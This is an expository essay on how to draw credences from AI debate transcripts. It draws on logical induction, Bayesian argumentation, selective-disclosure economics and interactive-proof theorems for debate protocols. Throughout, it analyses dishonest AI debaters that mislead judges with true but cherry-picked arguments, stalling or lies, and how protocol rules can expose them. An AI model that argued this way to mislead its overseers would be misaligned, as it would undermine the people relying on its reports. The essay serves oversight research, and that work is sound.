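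To represent this, Garber treats "A entails B" as an atomic sentence, so the probability calculation ignores its internal structure. He applies the Bayesian framework to one problem at a time, using only the sentences that matter to the person working on it. Any combination of true and false for those sentences counts as a possible state of the world, so she can be unsure whether A entails B and still be coherent. Garber adds one requirement, that anyone certain of both A and "A entails B" must also be certain of B. He proves that even with this requirement, she can be unsure of almost every entailment.

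In his numerical example, a scientist has a credence of 40% in a hypothesis, is certain of some old evidence, and has a credence of 40% that the hypothesis entails the evidence. Her credences are divided up like this:

| | Hypothesis entails evidence | Hypothesis doesn't entail evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When she discovers the entailment, she discards the right-hand column. Her credence in the hypothesis becomes 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%.

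So a deduction can raise a coherent person's credence. But her credence after the discovery depends entirely on the 0.3, which Garber chose. With the same starting credences, any value above 0.16 and up to 0.4 is also coherent, and the discovery could raise her credence to anywhere from just above 40% to 100%. With a value below 0.16, the discovery would lower it.

This freedom doesn't matter for 8,051. No number can be both prime and equal to 83 × 97, so the judge must give that combination a credence of zero, and her credence that 8,051 is prime must drop to zero when she learns that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Kovařík and Carey likewise point out that it is easy to see who won a debate about the solution to a system of equations, but that in a debate about which of two immigration policies is better for society, misleading arguments might allow a compelling lie to win. A judge might learn from the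 immigration debate that one policy's forecast depends on a particular assumption about wages. Garber's framework allows her to update on this, but it doesn't determine by how much.

To get a credence from one transcript, a judge would therefore need a way to choose her conditional credences before the debate. She would also need a way to add sentences during it, since the judge in the holiday example may never have considered passports before Alice mentioned them. Finally, she would need to allow for her own misunderstandings, such as the gpt-oss judge's reliance on a rule that wasn't in the code. A judge could conditionalise coherently on a false belief like that and still reach the wrong verdict.

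### Prices for unproved statements

Logical induction is a more ambitious repair, because it covers how a reasoner's credences in mathematical statements should develop over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credences are the prices at which she will buy or sell. A separate process keeps proving theorems. Roughly speaking, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from her using a strategy that can be computed reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

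Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 50 cents for a share in "this number is prime" for each of the 500 odd numbers between 7,500 and 8,500. A trader sells her one share in each, collects $250, and eventually pays out $109. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so if she keeps the price at 50 cents, the trader's profits grow without limit. To prevent this, she has to lower her prices, for example to 22 cents for numbers of this size. Another trader can then profit by checking for small divisors before trading, so she has to learn to take those into account too.

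Garrabrant and colleagues show that this requirement makes logical inductors learn to predict many of a theorem-proving process's results before the proofs arrive. The full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), also gives an algorithm that meets the requirement. Even statements that nobody can prove or disprove can have sensible prices. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid only when a proof appeared would be pricing a statement's provability rather than its truth. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by considering every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the proofs so far under the basic rules of logic. This also keeps the prices of a statement and its negation adding up to $1.

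The guarantees are hard for a debate judge to use because they are asymptotic, meaning that they describe the long run. A reasoner could set absurd prices for the first million days and still be a logical inductor if she set good ones from then on, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. The requirement therefore doesn't limit how wrong her price for "8,051 is prime" can be on the day she reads the debate.

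For one transcript to justify a credence, logical induction would need a bound on the judge's error by a given date, on the kind of question being debated. It would also need an account of how to treat arguments from debaters. Its theorem prover is reliable and eventually proves everything provable, while a transcript contains a few steps that the debaters selected. Logical induction explains where the judge's 22% could come from better than it explains how far one argument should move her.

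### The same argument at different strengths

Psychologists who study everyday arguments usually start by asking why some arguments are more convincing than others of the same form. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) propose in *The rationality of informal argumentation* that an argument's strength depends on its content and can be measured with Bayesian probability. They apply this to supposed fallacies, including the argument from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it is false.

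"Nobody has found a divisor of this number, so it is prime" is an argument from ignorance. For odd numbers between 7,500 and 8,500, its strength depends on how hard somebody looked:

- If the search covered only 3, 5 and 7, every prime passes, but so do about 31% of the other numbers. The likelihood ratio is about 3.3, which takes a judge from 22% to just under 50%.
- If the search covered every prime below 83, only three of the 391 other numbers pass. The ratio is about 130, which takes her to 97%.

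Both arguments fail a logic textbook's standards for the same reason, but only the weaker one deserves much suspicion. The same analysis supports Barnes's point that winning a debate is evidence only if the opponent argued competently.

An argument's strength may also depend on who makes it. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the Bayesian approach can capture important aspects of a source's reliability that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore. The debater's reliability and motives matter a great deal if the judge takes the product of 83 and 97 on trust, but the debater's reliability no longer matters if she does the multiplication herself.

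Of the repairs so far, Bayesian argumentation is the easiest to apply to a transcript, because it yields likelihood ratios that the reader can use directly. But the right ratios can be hard to find. I can count the numbers for which a search finds no divisors, but nobody has a comparable count for arguments about immigration policy. The reader also has to know how the arguments are related. If a debater says that 3 doesn't divide a number and then that 9 doesn't either, the second statement adds no evidence, because it follows from the first. A judge who multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for each would be too confident, and this kind of overlap would be much harder to spot in a long debate about policy.

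### Simulated controversies

In *Debate Dynamics* (2013), the philosopher Gregor Betz used computer simulations to study whether exchanging arguments brings people closer to the truth. In his framework, a person's position lists every statement as either accepted or rejected. Three statements allow eight positions, one of which is entirely true. A valid argument rules some positions out. For example, "p, therefore r" removes the two positions that combine accepting p with rejecting r, so anyone who holds one of them has to change position.

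A valid argument never rules out the true position, so if enough valid arguments accumulate, only that position is left. Until then, a valid argument can make someone's beliefs less accurate. Suppose p, q and r are all true, and Ann accepts p and q but rejects r. When she hears "p, therefore r", she can accept r, which makes all her beliefs true. But she can instead reject p, an equally small change that leaves her with only one true belief.

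*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework to model two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each debater follows a rule for choosing premises and conclusions, such as arguing from what the opponent accepts to something the opponent rejects. A rule is "bold" if it forces somebody to change position unless their beliefs are already true. When every accepted argument was valid, pairs with at least one debater following a bold rule tended to become the most accurate.

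In another version of the model, the debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments. An invalid argument removes the true position, and removed positions never return, so further debate can take both sides further from the truth. In long debates with such errors, the bold pairs lost their advantage to pairs more likely to reach a stalemate and stop. When errors were common, refusing to debate at all was often the equilibrium.

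This is a useful warning about long transcripts, but the result doesn't apply directly to AI debate. The simulated debaters have no judge to persuade and care about their own beliefs rather than winning, whereas AI debaters are usually told or trained to win. The size of the effect also depends on an error rate that Handfield and colleagues chose for the model.

Betz's *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods* connects the positions that the model produces to the credences that a reader needs. It treats arguments as constraints on how strongly a person may believe things. If a conclusion follows from two premises and a person has a credence of 90% in each, her credence in the conclusion must be at least 80%, because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 20%. With ten premises at 95% each, the minimum falls to 50%, and with twenty it falls to zero, so even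 a valid argument of that length needn't give her any confidence in the conclusion. Conversely, if she is sure that the conclusion is false, she must doubt at least one premise.

She could get one number instead of a range by giving equal weight to every position that the arguments haven't ruled out. Before "p, therefore r", four of the eight positions accept r. Afterwards four of the remaining six do, so her credence in r rises from 50% to 67%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is invalid and rules nothing out, she should take a weighted average of the two figures, which is 65%. This method gives her a credence after a single finite transcript, but the result depends on her error rate and on the equal weighting. Splitting one statement into several changes the number of positions, which may change her credence even without a new argument.

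## Correcting for arguments chosen to win

The calculation that took a reader to 65% treated "p, therefore r" as an argument the reader had come across by chance. But almost everything in a debate transcript is selected evidence, meaning evidence chosen by someone who wants a particular conclusion accepted. For example, the debater who truthfully reported that no prime below 83 divides 8,051 had a good reason to stop there, since 83 does. The reader should therefore update on the fact that each side chose these as its best arguments, which can be much weaker evidence than the arguments seem to be.

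A speaker can mislead without saying anything false by choosing which evidence to report. The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand flips it will land tails about a hundred times, and a reporter who mentions only those flips can convince a trusting listener that the coin favours tails. The LessWrong forum page *Filtered Evidence* notes that such evidence can still be useful if people treat it with care. In a debate, treating it with care means knowing the rules under which the debaters chose their evidence.

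### Ten cases

Suppose ten past cases bear on a claim. Each case favours the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the others. The reader can check any case she is shown, so nobody can lie about it.

| What happens | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
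| The reader draws three cases at random and all are favourable | 0.343 | 0.027 | 12.7 | 93% |
| An advocate who knows all ten shows three favourable ones | 0.998 | 0.617 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Two opposing advocates show three cases each | 0.616 | 0.616 | 1 | 50% |
| The reader demands seven favourable cases and the advocate produces them | 0.650 | 0.011 | 61 | 98% |
| The reader demands seven and the advocate can't produce them | 0.350 | 0.989 | 0.35 | 26% |

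The three favourable cases could be the same in all of the first three rows. When an advocate picks them, the reader learns only that at least three of the ten are favourable, which is likely even if the claim is false. When an opponent adds three unfavourable cases, she learns that between three and seven are favourable. This is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so her belief in the claim should not change, even though she has checked six true and relevant cases.

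Seven cases are much harder to find if the claim is false, so an advocate who meets a demand for seven provides strong evidence. The reader has to choose the demand well and set it in advance. If she demanded five, she would reach the right verdict 90% of the time, as often as if she had read all ten cases herself. Demanding three would lower that to 69%, because most advocates for a false claim could find three.

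### What silence reveals

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied situations in which an informed party can't lie but can leave things out. Suppose the advocate may show as many favourable cases as he likes, and the reader knows he has read all ten. If he shows three, she should infer that the other seven are unfavourable. The likelihood ratio is then about 1 to 30 against the claim, although he has shown her only evidence in its favour. An advocate with four favourable cases would show all four to avoid being mistaken for one with three, and the same applies to an advocate with five or six, so a sceptical reader learns which of the ten cases are favourable.

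Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may not be needed to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

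The ten cases show why opposed interests help. If each advocate can show every case that supports their side, they will reveal all ten between them, and a naive reader who just multiplies the likelihood ratios will get the right answer. AI debaters also have opposed interests, but their space is usually limited. When each advocate can show only three cases, the arguments cancel out, so the naive reader isn't misled but learns nothing.

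Silence is also harder to interpret if the reader doesn't know what the speaker knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who may or may not have learned the quality of a good. He announces high quality if he learns of it, but says nothing if he learns that the quality is low or doesn't learn it at all. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely and the seller learns the quality half the time. He is then silent about half of high-quality goods and all low-quality ones, so his silence should lower the buyer's credence in high quality from 50% to 33%. If she knew that he had learned the quality, his silence should lower her credence to zero.

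A reader who finds an unanswered objection in an AI debate faces the same uncertainty. The debater may have had no answer, but it may also have missed the objection or used its words on something else.

A reader can sometimes learn from silence on both sides. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which two parties argue before an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. He finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof so as to learn from an apparently inconclusive contest.

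As a simplified example, suppose answers A and B are equally likely. If A is right, its advocate can prove it 90% of the time, but if B is right, its advocate can prove it only 50% of the time. When neither advocate proves anything, the evidence favours B by 5 to 1, because A's advocate would probably have found a proof if A were right. An arbitrator who rules for B in these cases, and otherwise for whoever has a proof, will be wrong in 5% of all disputes. An arbitrator who investigates alone, discovers the truth 70% of the time and guesses the rest of the time will be wrong in 15%.

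In Shin's 1996 working paper, the advantage comes from increasing returns to each party's information. In the simplified example, better information helps A's advocate prove more and also makes his silence more revealing. The advantage disappears if both advocates can prove their answers 70% of the time. Two copies of the same AI model may be equally able to prove their answers, unless one side of the question is easier to prove.

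*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) is less favourable to adversarial procedures. In its model, evidence is costly to produce, and the adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, whereas an idealised inquisitorial court uses the average of a sample. The parties have better information but the investigator is neutral, and neither system is always better.

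Neutral selection matters a lot in the ten cases. A reader who draws three arguments at random and follows the majority will be right 78% of the time. If each side gives her three, she will be right only 69% of the time, and she does that well only because one side sometimes can't find three.

### Rules that make a choice informative

The reader can learn more from a limited number of arguments if the rules restrict how the debaters choose them. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a 1990 result by Fishman and Hagerty about a speaker who has several equally informative signals but can show only one. Under the best rule, the signals are put in order, and the listener takes the speaker's choice of one signal to mean that all the earlier ones were unfavourable.

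In the ten-case example, the advocate can show one case. If he chooses freely, a favourable case has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. Under the ordering rule, the cases are numbered and he will show the lowest-numbered favourable one. The ratio is then 2.3 if he shows case 1, exactly 1 if he shows case 2, and 0.43 if he shows case 3, which is evidence against the claim. The order can be arbitrary, as long as everybody knows it in advance.

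Glazer and Rubinstein's own model concerns replies. A listener has to choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects each favour one outcome, and the outcome favoured by more aspects is correct. Two debaters know which outcome each aspect favours, but the listener has time for only two arguments. Each argument truthfully reveals one aspect that supports the speaker. The five aspects can combine in 32 ways, and the best rule is the one that leads to the fewest wrong decisions across them.

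If only one debater speaks and any two favourable aspects are enough to win, the listener makes 10 mistakes. She can reduce this to 4 by requiring both aspects to come from the group {1, 2, 3} or both from the group {4, 5}. When the two debaters speak simultaneously, making one argument each, she can't do better than 5. When one debater replies to the other, she can get down to 3 with this rule:

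| First debater reveals aspect | Second debater wins by revealing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other. So the strength of an argument depends on what it answers, even though all five aspects are independent and carry equal weight. Suppose the first debater reveals aspect 1. In Glazer and Rubinstein's equilibrium, the first debater's outcome then has a 20% chance of being correct if the second debater replies with aspect 2, but a 75% chance if it replies with aspect 3. The chance is higher after aspect 3 because the second debater has effectively admitted that it couldn't use aspect 2.

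Glazer and Rubinstein think people already interpret some arguments this way. They asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, after an opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok has no bearing on the question. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners would take any other reply as an admission that education had got worse in Manila too. They regard these experiments as preliminary and don't offer the five-aspect model as a general theory of debate.

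*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives a rule that is more directly useful for AI debate. In its example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have been good or bad for productivity, so he asks two economists with opposing views for four historical examples each. Both can easily find four, so he learns nothing from the fact that they did. But suppose he announces that he will favour examples from countries with seven letters in their names. Because the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, the economist who has more examples to choose from is more likely to have suitable ones.

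In one version of the model, neither economist knows which examples the other has. The politician can then publish a random ranking of every possible set of four examples and pick whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. If one economist has 32 examples, they can form 35,960 sets. If the other has 8, they can form 70, so they have about a 0.2% chance of having the highest-ranked set.

The same method would make the debate about the ten cases more informative. Each side still shows three cases, but the reader ranks all possible sets of three at random in advance. If both sides produce a set, the likelihood ratio in favour of the side with the higher-ranked set is about 3.7 instead of 1. Across all debates, the reader's accuracy rises from 69% to 87%, close to the 90% she would get by reading everything.

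Heckett and Conitzer also prove that finding out whether any rule would always select the right winner is NP-complete in their model, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The more practical difficulty is that counting only helps if the right side has more evidence. This is a reasonable assumption for comparable historical examples, but a single counterexample can refute a mathematical claim however many examples support it.

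### When feature debates track the truth

Kovařík and Carey study debates about questions that depend on many separate facts, which they call features. In a feature debate of N rounds, each debater truthfully reveals one feature per round. The judge starts out knowing how probable each possible world is and updates on the 2N revealed features, ignoring why the debaters chose them. A debater's score depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate than its opponent's answer is.

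If the question depends on no more than N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With just one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey give several ways for this to happen, which are easier to picture with a bridge held together by 100 bolts:

- **Unequal burdens.** The bridge is safe only if every bolt is sound. An honest debater arguing that it is safe has to show all 100, whereas the opponent only has to avoid helping. If each bolt has an even chance of being faulty, the judge will still be at 50% after seeing 99 sound ones.
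- **Late decisions.** The question is whether the number of faulty bolts is odd or even. Under the same assumption, the judge stays at 50% until she has seen every bolt. If she expects faults to be very rare and the debaters keep revealing them, she will instead swing confidently from one answer to the other.
- **Stalling.** A dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem with the bridge. The judge's estimate collapses until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. In worse versions, the honest debater needs several turns to answer one argument.

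The confident swings can matter even though they happen in worlds that the judge had considered very improbable. If she is wrong about how common faults are, they can happen in ordinary worlds too.

A reader can check for some of these problems by rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed. Kovařík and Carey show that, in a feature debate, the advantage of speaking last sets a lower limit on the possible error. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A small change doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth, since in the odd-or-even example the result can stay at 50% whoever speaks first.

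They get better results for questions where the arguments are independent evidence. Each debater uses its strongest arguments, their order makes no difference, and the only error comes from evidence neither had time to present. If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the reader can put a limit on what is missing, because each side's remaining arguments are no stronger than the last one it used.

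After each side has presented three of the ten cases, four remain unseen. Each can change the odds by a factor of 7/3, so together they could change the odds by a factor of about 30 in either direction. For a reader at 50%, the full evidence would lead to a probability somewhere between 3% and 97%. If the unseen cases were weak, she could also be at 50%, but she would be much less uncertain about where the full evidence would put her.

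Debaters may also get close to the truth without covering every fact when some facts matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey consider questions in which each feature can have at most half as much influence as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. After 16 rounds, for example, the error is at most L/16.

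### Challenging a claim

The obvious reply to the bridge examples is that debaters shouldn't have to reveal bolts one at a time. An honest debater could claim that all 100 are sound and challenge the opponent to name a faulty one, so the judge would need to inspect only that bolt. Kovařík and Carey themselves suggest allowing such high-level claims. In their example, the debaters disagree about whether an image shows a dog or a cat, then narrow the disagreement to a brown patch and eventually to a single pixel, which the judge can check.

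Glazer and Rubinstein prove that challenges can help in their five-aspect model. Suppose the first debater must list three aspects in its favour, and the second wins only by showing that one of them is not. The first debater can give a list that nobody can refute if its outcome is correct, but otherwise any list must include an aspect that the opponent can refute. The listener therefore makes no mistakes, compared with at least three when debaters could only reveal favourable aspects, and she never checks more than one aspect.

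Kovařík has accepted that his specific counterexamples disappear if debaters can challenge each other's claims. He still expects similar problems in other forms, because any debate has some limit on how long a chain of reasoning a debater can explain to a given judge, and a true answer that needs a longer explanation will lose.

A claim that nobody disputes is also more credible if the opponent had a chance to challenge it, as Michael and colleagues suggested about their human debates. This doesn't apply to claims in the final statement, because the opponent has no chance to refute them.

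A debater caught in a lie may still be defending the right answer, since the false statement may be irrelevant to the answer, and a poor debater can defend a correct answer with false claims. Suppose the opponent exposes a falsehood 40% of the time when the answer being defended is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The exposure then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 against the answer, which would lower a reader's confidence in it from 50% to 40%.

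People who train debaters may still want the first debater caught lying to lose automatically, since this discourages lying. But a verdict under that rule shows who was caught, not the judge's opinion of the answer. Readers need to know which instructions the judge followed before they can use the verdict as evidence.

### When the correction is too hard to calculate

The ten cases are easy to analyse because the reader can list everything the advocate might have shown her. She can't do this for an open-ended argument about policy or mathematics. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has argued on LessWrong that reasoning about filtered evidence is very hard for any reasoner with limited computing power, even if the speaker tells only the truth.

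When a speaker says X, the listener learns both that X is true and that the speaker chose to say it. The second fact is hard to use correctly because she needs to know why the speaker chose X, which in the worst case could require predicting everything the speaker will say later. If the speaker is stating mathematical truths, for example, the listener would have to work out in advance which statements could be true together, but she isn't logically omniscient and may be listening because she can't do that. Even if her hypotheses include an accurate description of the speaker, she may be unable to calculate what follows from it.

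This is a worst-case argument, so it doesn't rule out rough corrections. But it suggests that a reader should prefer debates whose rules leave her less to work out, such as those with a demand set in advance, a random ranking or a challenge that ends with one checkable fact.

Courts also deal with selected evidence by excluding some of it. US federal courts generally admit evidence that makes a relevant fact more or less probable, but a judge can exclude it if a danger such as misleading or unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value. Designers of AI debates could train debaters to avoid similarly misleading or prejudicial arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge reads the transcript.

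It is unclear how much designers of AI debates should copy from the law, because its rules of evidence may have developed to serve purposes other than finding the truth. The privilege for communications between lawyers and their clients, for instance, keeps out relevant evidence to protect that relationship. Defenders of the comparison reply that such exceptions are few and that most evidence rules do aim at truth. Even where rules aim at truth, lawmakers may have been wrong about which kinds of evidence mislead people.

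Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* gives a theoretical reason for caution, because in its model an evidence rule can be good for a court without helping anybody reach more accurate beliefs. The law in this model discourages bad behaviour by making a person's fine depend on the evidence he presents, which costs more or less to produce depending on how he behaved. Truth finding has no direct role in this deterrence, and evidence that nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice for the system even when it is available.

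A reader can avoid much of the calculation by using likelihood ratios measured in tests. The debaters in those tests also chose their arguments to win, so the measured ratios already include the effects of selection. But the ratios will be too high if the new debaters are better at finding arguments. If the advocate in the earlier example had twenty cases to search instead of ten, three favourable ones would give a likelihood ratio of 1.04 instead of 1.6. The transcript would look similar and still contain nothing false, but it would be almost worthless as evidence.

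## Showing that the honest side can win

Complexity theorists have proved results like Glazer and Rubinstein's about challenges, but for much larger questions. They describe debates in which the debater with the correct answer has a winning strategy, meaning a way of playing that wins whatever the opponent does.

### Debate as an interactive proof

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is also sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except perhaps with a small probability. Debate adds a second prover with the opposite aim, and the verifier acts as the judge. By convention, Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it.

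The theorems replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its cube. For a question 100 characters long, the cube is a million steps, which a computer can run almost instantly. An algorithm that needed 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, would take far too long to be practical.

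Longer debates let such a judge settle harder questions. With one statement, Alice can show that 8,051 isn't prime by naming the divisor 83. With two, Alice can name the best holiday destination, and the judge can accept her answer if Bob can't name a better one. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

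Irving and colleagues state this as a theorem: for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because every PSPACE question can be written as a game in which Alice and Bob alternate moves and an easy test of the final position decides who wins. The answer to the question is yes exactly when Alice, who moves first, can force a win whatever Bob replies. For example, to settle whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, Alice and Bob can play it while the judge checks the rules and counts the score.

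The theorem allows a different judge for each problem. It doesn't show that a person reading arguments in English resembles any of them.

### A million steps in twenty rounds

Suppose a program starts with the number 1 and, at each step, triples its number and keeps the last two digits. Alice and Bob disagree about which number it reaches after 2^20, or 1,048,576, steps. The judge can triple a number, but not a million times. (This program repeats itself every 20 steps, but the method also works for programs with no such shortcut.)

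Alice first states the number at the halfway point. She is now claiming that the program gets from 1 to that number in the first half, and from that number to her final number in the second. If her final number is wrong, at least one of these claims is false, whatever halfway number she gave. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice states the number at its midpoint, and they repeat this on smaller and smaller stretches. After 20 rounds the disputed stretch is one step long, and the judge carries out that step herself.

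The end of such a debate might look like this:

| Rounds played | Steps in dispute | Alice's claim | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8 | 1 becomes 67 | 1 becomes 61 |
| 18 | 4 | 81 becomes 67 | 81 becomes 61 |
| 19 | 2 | 81 becomes 63 | 81 becomes 29 |
| 20 | 1 | 81 becomes 21 | 81 becomes 43 |

The judge multiplies 81 by 3, gets 243, and rules against Alice. If Alice had been right from the start and had stated the true number in every round, both halves would always have been true and Bob could not have won.

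Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes. Suppose Alice claims that 110 of the 500 odd numbers between 7,500 and 8,500 are prime, when the correct number is 109. She must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 110, so at least one is wrong. The debate moves to a half she got wrong, and she splits that one in the same way. After nine rounds she is wrong about a single number, perhaps 8,051, and the judge tests it.

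The debaters may have to do a lot of computation even though the judge does very little. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2^100 steps without repeating itself. A debate about it would take only 100 rounds, but an honest Alice would have to begin by giving the program's state after 2^99 steps, which would take her about 20 trillion years to compute at a billion steps per second. The 2018 theorem doesn't account for this problem because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

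### Putting questions to people

Many questions that people might want AI systems to debate include steps that nobody can program, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. Theorists represent these steps with a human-judgement oracle, a black box that takes a small question and returns the human answer. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), for example, the program that queries the oracle represents a plan in ordinary language, and each query is a request for human judgement on one question.

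A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same black box. Theorems about human judges need this property because nobody can write human judgement as equations. The halving argument relativises because, if the last disputed step is a question for a person, the judge asks a person.

The best-known theorem about interactive proofs is Adi Shamir's. He proved that a single prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE question, provided that the verifier can ask random questions. His proof doesn't carry over to questions that need human judgment, because it turns logic into algebra. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1. The verifier then catches lies by asking about other values, such as x = 7. A person can say whether a study is flawed (1)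 or not (0), but can't give an answer for 7. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box, and that making two provers compete is a way round this.

One prover can still be enough in special cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, and for oracles with a particular algebraic form. Chen, Kalai and Xi also object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Not every protocol assumes equal ability, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow the dishonest debater to be far more powerful. But no debate theorem helps if both debaters are dishonest or make the same mistake.

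### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which an honest debater doesn't need unlimited computing power. Let T be the number of steps it takes to answer the question without a debate. In their basic protocols, the honest debater can win with roughly T × log T steps, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge asks people doesn't grow with T.

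The simplest protocol uses cross-examination, an idea that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020. Alice writes out every step of the computation before Bob replies. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier results it depends on. In the tripling example, Bob would name the step where 81 becomes 21. Alice can't adapt her steps to his choice because she has already written them all. The rules also let each side question copies of the other that haven't seen the earlier exchange. With AI models, this only requires removing the earlier messages from the model's context.

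The guarantee needs these assumptions:

- The question comes with a procedure for answering it, and every step is either mechanical or a small question for a person. In another version Alice proposes the solution herself, but people must be able to check it by such a procedure.
- Each question for a person has one fixed answer.
- The honest debater can carry out all T steps.
- The honest debater can predict the human answers accurately, because only the judge consults real people.

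The first assumption excludes an AI system that reaches the answer in a way no person could follow, even with a lot of time.

A second protocol allows for disagreement between people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a plan to review research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step of the plan excludes clearly flawed studies. Alice states the probability that a randomly chosen person would call a given study flawed, perhaps 75%. A fresh copy of each debater then picks a random number between 0 and 1. If they pick 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33, and the protocol keeps the 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the debate continues as if the study were flawed. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other picks at random. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people.

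Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long procedure, so the theorem needs a Lipschitz condition. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most a small amount changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K times that amount. A procedure that asks one random person and reports the answer has a K of about 1. K is over 400 for a procedure that asks 1,000 people and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because if each person has a 0.1% chance of giving the opposite answer, the result changes 43% of the time. The number of questions the judge asks people grows with K², and the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

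Under these conditions, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of debates when her claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 40% against an honest Bob when it is false. One win for Alice therefore has a guaranteed likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises a reader's confidence in her claim from 50% to 60%. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, but it can still be very large. For K = 1, the judge has to tell whether Alice's stated probability is off by more than about 1/600. To do this, the published protocol samples about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. The constants in proofs like this are often far larger than necessary, but even an opinion poll with that margin of error would need about 350,000 answers.

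### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power and no step requires human judgement. A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that is always enough.

Suppose the computation is a circuit of about a million gates, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes 20 bits, then its output and two inputs, which take one bit each. That makes 23 bits out of more than a million. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

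The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who chooses where to read each bit after seeing the previous ones has one possible place to read the first bit, two for the second and four for the third. Over 19 bits that adds up to only 524,287 possible places, so 19 bits aren't enough if the answer depends on all of a million input bits.

For any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise this as about 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard it is, though that figure is really the minimum. If checking the debate directly would take a circuit with a trillion gates, their bound is still only 43 bits.

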